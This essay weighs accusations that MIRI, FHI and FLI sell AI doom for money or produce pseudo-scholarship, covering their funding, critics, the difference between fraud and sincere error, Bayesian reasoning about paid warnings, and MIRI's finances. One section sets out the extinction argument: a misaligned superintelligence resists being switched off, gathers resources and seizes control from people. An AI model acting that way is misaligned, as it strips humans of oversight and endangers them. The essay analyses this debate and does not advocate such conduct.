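# Accusations that MIRI, FHI and FLI are pseudo-intellectual or sell AI apocalypse for money, and how they hold up

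## What are MIRI, FHI and FLI, and who accuses them of what?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did much to bring the idea that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity into public debate. All three belong to the field of AI safety, meaning research and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The term used to refer to more modest goals, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. In this dispute, it often refers specifically to the risk of human extinction. "Doomers" is a mostly hostile label for people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Critics have gone further, calling the institutes scams, cults, pseudo-scholars and a fear industry paid by a few rich donors.

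### The three organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded MIRI, the oldest of the three, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its original purpose, nearly the opposite of its present one, was to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recalled in its strategy update of early 2024 that the founders had assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the institute's aim from its Form 990, the yearly tax return that US non-profits must make public, as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky then decided that the assumption about morality was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to what the field now calls alignment, which means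 making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend.

MIRI is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it pays no income tax and can take tax-deductible gifts. In its first decade or so, it built a following as much as a research programme. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning that gave rise to the website LessWrong and the rationalist community, and the institute helped run a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, until 2012. From 2013, under its present name, it concentrated on mathematics. When the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant in 2016, the foundation's staff described it as a non-profit working on computer science and mathematics research.

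That description no longer fits MIRI. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The attention that followed the release of ChatGPT persuaded the leadership that governments might act in time even if researchers could not, and MIRI made "broad public communication and policy change" its top priority, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It wants an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, added a dissent to the strategy update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run.

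MIRI's output now looks like that of a campaign. Its writers run a news and analysis channel, and MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), which launched the channel, also mentions a viral TikTok clip of Soares and a segment on Fox News. In the autumn of 2026 MIRI was giving away 1,000 e-books and circulating a memo on what Chinese officials have said about governing AI. A separate team is working on the details of how a halt could operate, which was one of the plans in MIRI's appeal for funds (MIRI, 2025). MIRI is not short of money at the moment. Gifts that included $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

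The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at the University of Oxford in 2005 as a unit of the Faculty of Philosophy, not an independent company or charity. Part of its funding came from outside grants and gifts, including from Elon Musk, according to 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*. Its mission was to study humanity's big-picture questions, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and it popularized the term "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the word in its title, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

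According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), relations with the faculty soured, and the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is only FHI's side of the story, and Sandberg (2024) warned in the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that its history would be neither unbiased nor complete. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, so the accusation that it sells AI apocalypse for money can only apply to its past conduct.

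FLI dates from 2014. Its founders were the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, a Techdirt article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, one of the field's most persistent critics. Like MIRI, FLI is a US public charity, but it does more grantmaking and campaigning than research of its own. It is best known for its open letter of 22 March 2023, which called for AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Weiss-Blatt, who is critical of the letter, notes that many who signed it did not believe AI posed an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers.

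The three bodies share donors and a social world. Much of the money in AI safety comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to give money and time where they do the most good. Many of its members are longtermists, who think we should give heavy weight to the welfare of people in the far future. Tallinn is also the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that supports MIRI. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of its money, and by July 2022 it had given MIRI over $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It also funds some of the people who write about the dispute. *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen's primer for journalists, discloses at the start that Coefficient Giving funds the centre where Justen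 works.

### The argument for extinction

Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Engineers train such a system rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that training produces the goals they want. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more of it if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A superintelligence with somewhat wrong goals would therefore have reason to take control from people, and because it would be smarter than they are, it would probably succeed. People would then die because the system had used the things they need to live for something else, not because it hated them. Nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, so the first attempt has to work.

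Kaste (2025) outlined the argument more briefly in an NPR report featuring Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. The three organisations have given the argument different weight. MIRI's leaders call extinction the default outcome and want all AI development to stop until somebody solves alignment. FLI asked for a six-month pause in 2023. FHI studied AI as one of several dangers.

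A critic of the argument can doubt that superintelligence is coming, that training will leave its goals so far astray, or that wrong goals lead to a seizure of control. A fair number of the accusations address none of these points and instead target the character or finances of the people who accept the argument's conclusion.

### The accusations in order

Some of the earliest complaints came from inside LessWrong. Around 2015, a disillusioned member announced they were leaving the site, saying that Yudkowsky's essays taught people to trust thought experiments over real ones. The member argued that well-meaning readers had learned, without empirical evidence, to disparage technical progress that might relieve a great deal of suffering. They objected to MIRI's way of reasoning but did not accuse anyone of lying, and they thought FLI was doing the right kind of work. Another member questioned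 this distinction between MIRI and FLI, because about a fifth of the references in the research agenda that accompanied an FLI open letter came from MIRI's circle or shared its premises. Defenders also replied that thought experiments are useful for deciding which hypotheses deserve attention.

AI researchers who dismissed the worry had other reasons. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *The New York Times* in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, that without a better understanding of intelligence such speculations would "remain in the realm of science fiction" and could not be a basis for policy. Grba (2025) later quoted the passage with approval in *Insidious Imaginaries*. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI at Meta, granted that human-level AI was on its way but trusted developers to hold back. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes him as saying in a public debate with Yoshua Bengio, "If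 it's dangerous, we won't build it." But Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who are at least as eminent as Mitchell and LeCun, joined the people giving the warning.

Timnit Gebru, a former Google AI researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of the idea of human extinction, broadened the criticism from a method to a whole outlook. They coined the label TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists hope to improve human beings through technology. Extropians and cosmists hope for indefinite growth and a spread into space, and singularitarians expect machine intelligence to improve itself suddenly and rapidly. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in people and ideas, and share a dream of an immense technological future that makes harm to people living now look small. They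 see accelerationists, who want advanced AI as fast as possible, and doomers as two branches of the same family, which they trace back to eugenics.

FHI is the most open to that last criticism. Bostrom wrote in a 1996 email that white people were more intelligent than black people, and in a 2002 essay he listed "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might outbreed more intelligent ones, among the risks to humanity. He apologised for the email in 2023, but Grba complains that the apology did not retract the claim about race and intelligence. If the complaint is just, it is a reason to be wary of Bostrom's views on what future humanity should want, but it does not affect the argument about misaligned goals. The TESCREAL critique also doesn't require anyone to be a fraud. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, which uses the term just as critically,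 credits both doomers and accelerationists with sincerity.

In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, from June 2024, Torres also accused the doomers of having started the race they deplore. Torres notes that two of the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, spoke at MIRI's Singularity Summit in 2010, and that one of them, Demis Hassabis, obtained $1.85 million from the investor Peter Thiel after the event. Torres also notes that Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for its rival Anthropic. The accusation applies to MIRI through Yudkowsky and to FLI through Tallinn. Torres attributes the doomers' behavior mostly to vanity, saying they thought that somebody would eventually build advanced AI and that it had better be people as clever as themselves. Torres adds that some of them now use the danger to gain more power.

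At the end of 2023, Weiss-Blatt criticised the funding of AI risk work in Techdirt. Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014, creating a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that moved extreme claims from the press into legislation. The article names FLI for its letter and MIRI for Yudkowsky's demand that states be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Much of it concerns others, such as the Center for AI Safety and the company Conjecture, and it does not mention FHI. The spending is on record, but it is less clear what it proves. Donors who fear AI will naturally fund people who already fear it, so the funding records would look the same whether or not the money had shaped the recipients' beliefs.

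The most academic of the attacks, and the one with the strongest phrase, is *Insidious Imaginaries* by Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade. Its abstract lists "intellectual charlatanism" among the things that make speculation about AI troublesome and sometimes harmful. Its main subjects are existential risk studies and effective altruism. Grba argues that central terms such as "humanity's long-term potential" are vague and morally loaded. Scholars in the field multiply the value of an outcome by its probability even where nobody knows the probability. Superintelligence would also be a unique event, so there are no past cases to check a forecast against. These are serious points about method, and some of them come from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves.

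In his book, Bostrom argues that control is a useful means to almost any goal, so a system could seek it without caring about domination at all. Grba objects that software built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but this doesn't refute Bostrom's argument.

It is also unclear whom Grba means by the phrase about charlatans. Grba's examples of profound-sounding emptiness are the AI researcher Joscha Bach, the physicist Michio Kaku and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, none of whom is a founder or leader of any of the three institutes. The paper criticises Bostrom at length and Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* more mildly. FHI and FLI as organisations appear in a note on funding, which calls Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, a co-founder of FLI, though the list in Techdirt does not include him. The paper does not mention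 MIRI. Grba also separates existential risk studies from AI safety research, by which the paper means designing reliable systems, so the criticism mostly does not cover technical alignment work.

In November 2025 David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that public distrust of AI came from a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Roytburg (2025), *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, a report for Fortune, Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's research, which by then put the donors' spending at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest giver. As proof that "propaganda money" had worked, he cited polls in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy answered that AI could do a great deal for science and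 economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed.

Sacks's poll figures show a difference between China and the United States but not its cause, and the two countries differ in more than one foundation's grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better objection when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. He cited no poll, but if he is right, most people's main worries about AI are not the ones the supposed propaganda promotes.

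More accusations followed in the autumn of 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the subject filled the news. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) charged the rationalist community with salvation stories, abusive experiments and race science, and asked why the public should trust its alumni. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagined a world in which drone safety money went to bloggers who feared that superintelligent dogs would learn to fly drones, while nobody paid engineers to study collisions with passenger jets. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, found it bizarre that an industry would call its product essential and inevitable but also quite likely to kill everyone. Gyges (2026) was the harshest, alleging in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*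 that Yudkowsky's circle has to hide what it is to be taken seriously, and that everyone else in AI safety serves as its smokescreen.

Calling a group a cult is a claim about how its members live and whom they obey. That may matter a great deal to those who were hurt, but it matters here only to the extent that it implies that the group conceals things, as Gyges alleges, or that outsiders cannot correct its thinking.

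### Four charges

Most of the accusations fall under four charges. The first is that the people who warn about AI don't believe what they say, and say it for money or power. The second is that they may believe it, but the research behind it is poor or empty. The third is that they are sincere, but would be less sure, or less loud, if donors did not reward alarm. The fourth is that the warnings draw funds and attention away from people who are suffering now.

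Evidence for one of these accusations is not evidence for the others. A researcher's motives don't determine whether the work is good or its conclusions are right, and even honest, competent people can fairly be accused of distracting from other problems. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Techdirt quotes, said that the half billion dollars spent on existential risk from AI could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria. That works out at $5,000 a life, whatever anyone's motives were. Whether it makes the complaint of distraction fair depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether the money makes it any less likely, and both are disputed.

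Few of the named critics allege deceit outright. Sacks comes close when speaking of propaganda, as does Gyges when speaking of concealment. Grba describes insincerity and hypocrisy, but in speculation about AI generally. Weiss-Blatt calls the movement top-down rather than grassroots, which could be true even if it were full of believers. Calling the organizations a "scam" therefore goes further than most of the critics cited in support of that charge.

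Critics on the left and the right share suspicions about the organisations' motives, scholarship and donors, but they want opposite policies. Sacks has long pushed for no regulation of AI. Grba wants stronger public oversight, and Greenwood holds up as a model the slow, bureaucratic way the United States came to regulate drones. The two sides also differ over the charge that talk of apocalypse distracts from other harms. For a sceptic such as Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, the neglected harms include disinformation, faulty facial recognition and sexual images made without consent. These are all reasons to restrain the industry, so critics who want it left alone have little reason to raise them.

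The post *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* describes a debate with three sides. "Realists", who care about present harms, side with "boosters" against the doomers on extinction, and with the doomers against the boosters on whether AI is dangerous at all. There may be more than three sides. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of voices and ideologies, and Justen notes that one AI bill put Steve Bannon in the same camp as Elizabeth Warren. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) had already contrasted worry about the far future with alarm at chatbots and deepfakes, and its title accuses every faction of wanting power.

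Much of the criticism is aimed at "doomers" in general. Roytburg's account of Sacks's post mentions none of the three institutes, and Weiss-Blatt's map of the field includes hundreds of entities. So for each institute, one has to ask which charges could apply, as well as whether they are true.

All four accusations could apply to MIRI. It published research for two decades, which outsiders can assess. It now raises money by warning about AI, so it is reasonable to question its honesty and its donors. It can also be accused of being a distraction, more so since it became a campaigning organization.

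FHI was a university institute and should be judged on its scholarship. It took money from rich men with an interest in AI, so the question of whether funding biased its judgement applies to its past work too. The accusation that it was a business selling the apocalypse fits poorly, because its staff worked inside an Oxford faculty that eventually would not let them raise funds.

FLI does comparatively little research, so the complaint about scholarship applies mostly to the projects it funds and to books by its founders. It mainly gives grants and seeks publicity, and the more serious charges concern its donors and where public attention goes. The 2023 letter calling for a pause is the obvious example. Musk, who had given FLI money, signed it and announced his own AI company four months later. According to ITPro Today, some people in the industry suspected that the pause was meant to help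 him catch up.

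## How can a scam be told from a sincere mistake?

Someone commits fraud by knowingly making a false statement to get money from a person who relies on it. An institute that raises millions by warning of a catastrophe that never comes has been wrong, but it hasn't defrauded anyone if its staff believed the warning. People who suspect that Musk signed the pause letter to buy time for his own company have a similar but broader charge in mind, that he said something he didn't mean because he stood to gain by it.

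### Lies and looting

The test is hard to apply to forecasts. Nobody can show today that "AI will probably kill everyone" is false, let alone that the speaker knows it is. But a person who tells donors to expect extinction, and privately doesn't expect it, has lied about their own beliefs, whatever happens later. A charity also lies if it collects money for research it has quietly stopped doing. Private messages, testimony from former staff, or financial accounts that don't match the fundraising appeals could prove such a lie. A failed prediction or a high salary would not.

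The falsehood also has to matter to the person who pays. In its 2025 appeal for funds, MIRI wrote that its main focus from 2000 until about 2022 was technical research to let people build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. That is wrong for the first few years, when the founders were trying to hasten such AI, as MIRI's chief executive had publicly recalled the year before. Read literally, MIRI made a false statement that it had reason to know was false, while asking for money. It would still be silly to call this fraud, because the sentence summarizes about 22 years in one line, and it is hard to imagine a donor in 2025 who gave because of what MIRI was doing in 2001.

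US charity law also has a rule that can be broken without anyone lying. It bans private inurement, which is the use of any part of a charity's net earnings for the private benefit of its insiders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), an insider is anyone with enough control or influence over the charity, whatever their job title, and any amount of inurement is grounds for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to revoke the charity's tax exemption. A charity may pay insiders fairly for their work, but it may not give them unreasonable pay, loans on favourable terms, inflated rents or personal use of its property.

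Since 1996 the IRS has had a milder penalty for public charities. It can tax the insider 25% of any benefit they received beyond the value they gave, and a further 200% if they don't correct it in time. A manager who knowingly took part can owe 10%, up to $20,000 per transaction. A separate ban on "private benefit" also covers benefits to outsiders, but allows incidental amounts.

The IRS's *Determination Letter 202527015* (2025) gives an example of a proven case. Bank and mortgage records showed that a charity's money was spent on a personal home loan, property taxes, groceries, meals and travel for the founder's benefit. Even after summonses, the charity produced no records showing that any of this spending served its purposes, and the IRS found no effort to correct it. None of the critics named so far has offered similar evidence about MIRI or FLI. (The rule never applied to FHI, which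 was part of a British university.) Such evidence would also be of little use in judging whether a founder believed the warnings, since a sincere founder could still misuse a charity's money and an insincere one could take only a reasonable salary.

### Sincere nonsense

Pseudo-scholarship needs a different test, because a person can produce it without lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1980s essay "On Bullshit" is a useful starting point. Frankfurt argued that a liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. If pseudo-scholarship requires that indifference, MIRI's staff aren't guilty of it as long as they care about being right about AI.

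Moberger (2020), in *Bullshit, Pseudoscience and Pseudophilosophy*, thinks sincerity is not enough to clear someone of bullshit. Many astrologers sincerely believe in astrology, but it is still bullshit. Moberger defines bullshit as a culpable lack of "epistemic conscientiousness", meaning that the person could respond to reasons and evidence but fails to do so. Pseudoscience is bullshit with scientific pretensions, and pseudophilosophy is bullshit with philosophical ones. Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* takes a similar view of fake news. The inventor of a story may not care whether it is true, but readers who believe it and pass it on are spreading bullshit in good faith. Chris Heffer, whose account the post discusses, proposes "reckless disregard of evidence" as the defining feature of bullshit.

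On either account, someone can be sincere and still produce pseudo-scholarship. They can also be right, since Moberger allows that a pseudoscientific claim may happen to be true. MIRI's position outside the universities is not evidence against its work, and being part of Oxford did not guarantee the quality of FHI's, because Moberger describes pseudophilosophy as a mostly academic enterprise.

Everyone argues badly now and then, so Moberger looks for a lack of care in fallacies that turn up systematically, such as personal attacks, straw men, false dilemmas and cherry-picked evidence. He also suggests asking what an impressive phrase means. A serious writer will say which of several possible meanings they intended, while an obscurantist will call the question naive or answer with another phrase just as unclear. Grba's complaint that "humanity's long-term potential" is vague can be tested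 by asking the scholars who use the phrase what they mean and seeing whether the answer is definite enough to argue with.

Another of Moberger's signs of bullshit is the use of a plausible but trivial claim to make an interesting but implausible one seem credible. The claim that engineers cannot yet choose exactly what goals an AI system will acquire is modest and fairly easy to defend, while the claim that everyone will die is neither. A writer who moves from the first to the second without defending the steps between them is careless in this way, but one who defends them may be mistaken without being a bullshitter. How the institutes behave when a prediction fails is also evidence of whether they are bullshitting.

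The accusers have to pass too. Personal attack is on Moberger's list, and a good part of the case against "doomers" consists of it.

To prove that AI safety is a distraction, a critic would have to show that the money or attention would otherwise have gone to people who are suffering now, and would have done more good there. Pinker's calculation about malaria addresses part of the second point but not the first.

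### What a paid warning is worth

Much of the argument about donors concerns something well short of fraud, namely how far to believe people whose income depends on what they say. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. An expert with nothing to gain looks into it and issues a warning. Such an expert would do so with probability 0.8 if the danger is real, and with probability 0.1 if it isn't. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate:

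(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

Now suppose the warning comes from a paid advocate, who would give it with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it isn't:

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.095 / 0.905 ≈ 10.5%

The advocate is more likely than the expert to warn of a real danger, but would be almost as likely to warn if there were none. The expert's warning is eight times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, while the advocate's is only about 1.06 times as likely. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, wrote a post on this principle titled "Yes Requires the Possibility of No". Zack Davis writes in *If Clarity Seems Like Death to Them*, a memoir of falling out with the rationalists, that a signal someone is certain to send gives the listener no information.

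The estimate did not fall below 10%, though. A paid warning is close to worthless as testimony, but it is not evidence of safety, so people who conclude that doomers must be wrong because they profit from their warnings are also mistaken. On these numbers, the reader's estimate would drop only if the advocate fell silent, and then to about 5%.

An argument is also different from testimony. If an advocate sets out premises and reasoning that readers can check, it doesn't matter who is paying, just as a valid proof is still valid if the mathematician was bribed. But few readers can check every premise about how neural networks learn, and an advocate may leave out awkward facts, so readers still need to trust the advocate to some extent. The best remedy is to read what capable opponents say about the same premises.

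The discount applies to accusers as well. If the 10% is the chance that AI safety is a racket, and the speaker is an AI investor who would call it a racket either way, the reader's estimate again moves to about 10.5%. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and LeCun was running AI at Meta when he assured an audience that developers would hold back. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but their word alone shouldn't change anyone's estimate much. People who speak against their own interest deserve more weight. If an employee with a lot to lose would warn with probability 0.3 when a danger is real and only 0.02 when it isn't, a warning from that employee raises the reader's estimate from 10% to 62.5%, more than the disinterested expert's warning did.

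Whether MIRI's staff resemble the paid advocate depends on the 0.9 figure, a guess about what they would say if there were no danger. That figure could be high even if money changed nobody's mind, because donors pick people who already fear AI, and those who looked into the matter and saw no danger mostly went into other work. Every employee could be honest under this kind of selection, but it makes agreement among people who work in AI safety poor evidence that they are right.

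Timing helps a little to tell the two apart. Yudkowsky was worried about the dangers of AI by about 2003, years before effective altruism existed to fund such work, so its money can't explain why he began to worry, though it could help explain why he still does.

### Do they mean it?

Most of the evidence on sincerity comes from MIRI, and for MIRI it is fairly good. Yudkowsky has said much the same thing for two decades, in private as well as in public. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he told Holden Karnofsky, who later ran that foundation, that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem of friendly AI on its own. MIRI's job was therefore to gather people who could map the theoretical problems, "and find enough money to fund them". Consistency alone proves little, since a con man also has to stick to his story, and Karnofsky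 had influence over grants. MIRI's changes of position are better evidence, because both might have annoyed its backers. It first decided that the AI it was founded to hasten might be a disaster, and later that its research into preventing the disaster had largely failed.

Some have also made personal choices that would be strange if they were pretending. Soares, now MIRI's president, has stopped saving for retirement because he thinks AI could wipe out humanity within the next decade, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026). He puts the risk above 50%. If he doesn't believe this, he is foolishly risking his financial security in old age for publicity. However, the public has only his word that he has stopped saving, and the sacrifice is smaller if he can start again later. Without retirement savings, he would also depend more on his salary, which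 comes from an institute that raises money by warning about AI.

Admissions of failure are harder to fake, because anyone can read them. Soares told supporters in 2020 that MIRI's main research push hadn't worked. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, usually known as "Death with Dignity", that put humanity's chances of survival close to zero. Someone selling hope would not have written either. But a critic in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* complains that "MIRI apologists" accepted the 2022 post calmly when it should have been a "halt, melt, catch fire moment", rationalist slang for dropping everything and rethinking from the start. The complaint has some merit. MIRI did change what it does, but the failure of its research became part of the case for paying it to raise the alarm, which makes the admission weaker evidence of sincerity than one that ended the appeals for money.

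Davis reports that Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, was unnerved by fears about short timelines and dangerous information that she thought were poorly supported. Jack Gallagher, who was there at the same time, recalled that people he respected had decided the world would end very soon, and were "making it extremely difficult for us to check their work". These accounts are some of the best evidence that the people at MIRI were not pretending, since there would be little point in frightening their own staff with a story meant for donors. They are also evidence of the carelessness that Moberger describes. A sincere institute can still be so secretive that outsiders, and even insiders, have no good way to find its mistakes.

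MIRI's leaders have not always been candid, either. Davis recounts an example from Ben Hoffman, a former employee of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Soares once wrote publicly that he was "excited" to see OpenAI join the field, then explained in private that he meant something closer to "terrified". The story is second-hand, and Davis concedes that most adults would dismiss it as ordinary press-release language. It does show that MIRI's staff can misstate their views in public to be diplomatic. But Soares was understating his alarm, and critics who accuse MIRI of scaremongering for money would need an example of staff exaggerating it.

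Hoffman argues more broadly that effective altruist institutions distort information because they have incentives to seek power. This is a version of the most serious reply to the evidence of sincerity, which is that honest people reason towards conclusions that benefit them and may not notice. Someone whose job depends on an alarming conclusion may doubt good news and welcome bad news, becoming a little surer with each article than the facts warrant. People can also be swayed by friends who share the belief, a reputation built on it, or twenty years of work that would look wasted if it were false.

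Nothing Soares does with his pension can rebut this argument, because it grants that he means what he says. But the same argument can be made against anyone with a job and an opinion, including the founders of AI companies, who have far more money at stake than MIRI's staff, and critics whose audiences enjoy hearing about doomers. To be more than an insinuation, it needs a prediction that can be checked. If pay were driving belief, people should grow more alarmed after receiving grants, or funded researchers should become more alarmed than unfunded ones who were equally worried to begin with. Simply comparing funded and unfunded people isn't enough, because donors choose whom to fund and may favor those who are already alarmed.

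### The quarrel on LessWrong

*A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning*, a LessWrong post by Zack Davis, contains one of the bluntest accusations that Yudkowsky was taking money under false pretences. The post is mainly about a long dispute with Yudkowsky and others over whether people may redefine words such as "woman" out of kindness. Towards the end, Davis writes that rationalists had been paying rent to a moral authority that had no concrete plan "other than run out the clock" and kept up a semblance of dialogue in ways "well-calibrated to continue to generate revenue".

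One reader, iceman, in a thread on *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, took this to mean that Yudkowsky had no workable plan for alignment and had "decided to just live off our donations". Another member, Said Achmiz, asked whether anyone was really claiming that, and said such a grave accusation would need serious evidence. iceman answered that the claim about donations was a reading of Davis's post, while the claim about having no plan was an intuition based on MIRI "mostly not accomplishing anything of note over the last decade". MIRI had worked for years on decision theory, the study of rational choice, which seemed irrelevant to the kind of AI that companies were now building. Its people had also made bad predictions and, in iceman's view, doubled down when they should have said "oops". iceman argued that MIRI would have lost its funding if it had admitted its mistakes.

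The items on that list, if true, show that MIRI failed or was stubborn, but not that Yudkowsky was pretending to work. A member called jimrandomh replied that MIRI had in fact run a research programme on machine learning, declared it a failure, and only then begun to say that the world was doomed. Another commenter thought the lack of a concrete plan counted in Yudkowsky's favour, because they would expect an honest person facing a problem that hard not to have one. A third described iceman's summary as "basically obviously false", but accepted that people who don't share Yudkowsky's view of the world could reasonably suspect MIRI of rationalising.

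Davis then disowned the passage, calling it "egregiously terrible writing" that summarized things Hoffman had said at the time. The rewritten version alleged nothing worse than keeping quiet about taboo subjects to protect one's work. The original passage had been iceman's only evidence that Yudkowsky had stopped working.

An accuser could still question MIRI's fundraising around 2019. The commenter who called the charge false also guessed that MIRI had something like a plan in 2017, but by 2019 not much of one that Yudkowsky himself believed in. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser was its first in six years, so the previous one was in about 2019, and Soares didn't announce the failure until December 2020. If the guess is right, MIRI may have asked the public for money while its founder was losing faith in the plan. That would be uncomfortable, but people often doubt a project for a year before they give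 it up, and the same commenter says others at MIRI were still working on projects they thought worthwhile. After the announcement, MIRI ran no fundraiser for almost five years, which it could afford because it had received a large gift in cryptocurrency. Yudkowsky told an interviewer that MIRI was holding on to the money until it found a use that would actually help, and that he wasn't sure what he would do with another $50 million.

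## Where does their money come from, and who is paid?

In 2021, an anonymous investor donated the cryptocurrency that let MIRI go so long without a fundraiser. MIRI sold it for $15,592,829, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). That was more than the institute spent in the nine years from 2010 to 2018. MIRI's income has been uneven for years, with lean stretches between a few very large gifts, so figures for any single year can be misleading.

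### MIRI's donors

Peter Thiel was one of MIRI's first rich backers. In the winter of 2005–06 he led an appeal that matched donations up to $100,000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists his foundation among the twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000. The others include Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Vitalik Buterin and three anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

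The institute also used to earn some money. In 2011 it took in $282,134 for services, 30% of its income, and most of that probably came from the Singularity Summit. Its staff told GiveWell (2011) that the conference made a slight profit. They put salaries at about $80,000 a year for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Michael Vassar, then the president, and $36,000 for Anna Salamon. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. MIRI later sold the conference and had almost no earned income until 2025.

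Open Philanthropy was one of MIRI's main funders from 2016. It gave $500,000 that year, $3.75 million in 2017 and about $7.7 million, spread over two years, in 2020. Those three grants make up most of the $14.7 million it had given by July 2022.

During the cryptocurrency boom of 2021, an anonymous investor gave MIRI about $15.6 million. The investor let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million of it each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million or so from 2025. In the same week as that gift, Vitalik Buterin unexpectedly gave MIRI Ethereum worth $4,378,159, according to MIRI. Together, the two gifts made up 77% of MIRI's donations that year.

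The table covers the years that followed. Its figures up to 2024 come from the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The 2025 figures come from the audited accounts in MIRI's *Financial Statements*, which do not list individual salaries.

| Year | Gifts and grants | Spending | Net assets at year end | Yudkowsky's salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.2m | $0.9m | $2.2m | $103,120 |
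| 2017 | $5.8m | $2.1m | $7.6m | $125,000 |
| 2020 | $7.6m | $7.7m | $9.6m | $149,829 |
| 2021 | $25.8m | $6.8m | $29.6m | $166,490 |
| 2022 | $1.6m | $5.3m | $23.8m | $188,233 |
| 2023 | $1.2m | $6.9m | $19.7m | $573,477 |
| 2024 | $0.6m | $6.5m | $15.2m | $599,970 |
| 2025 | $2.3m | $7.7m | $12.4m | – |

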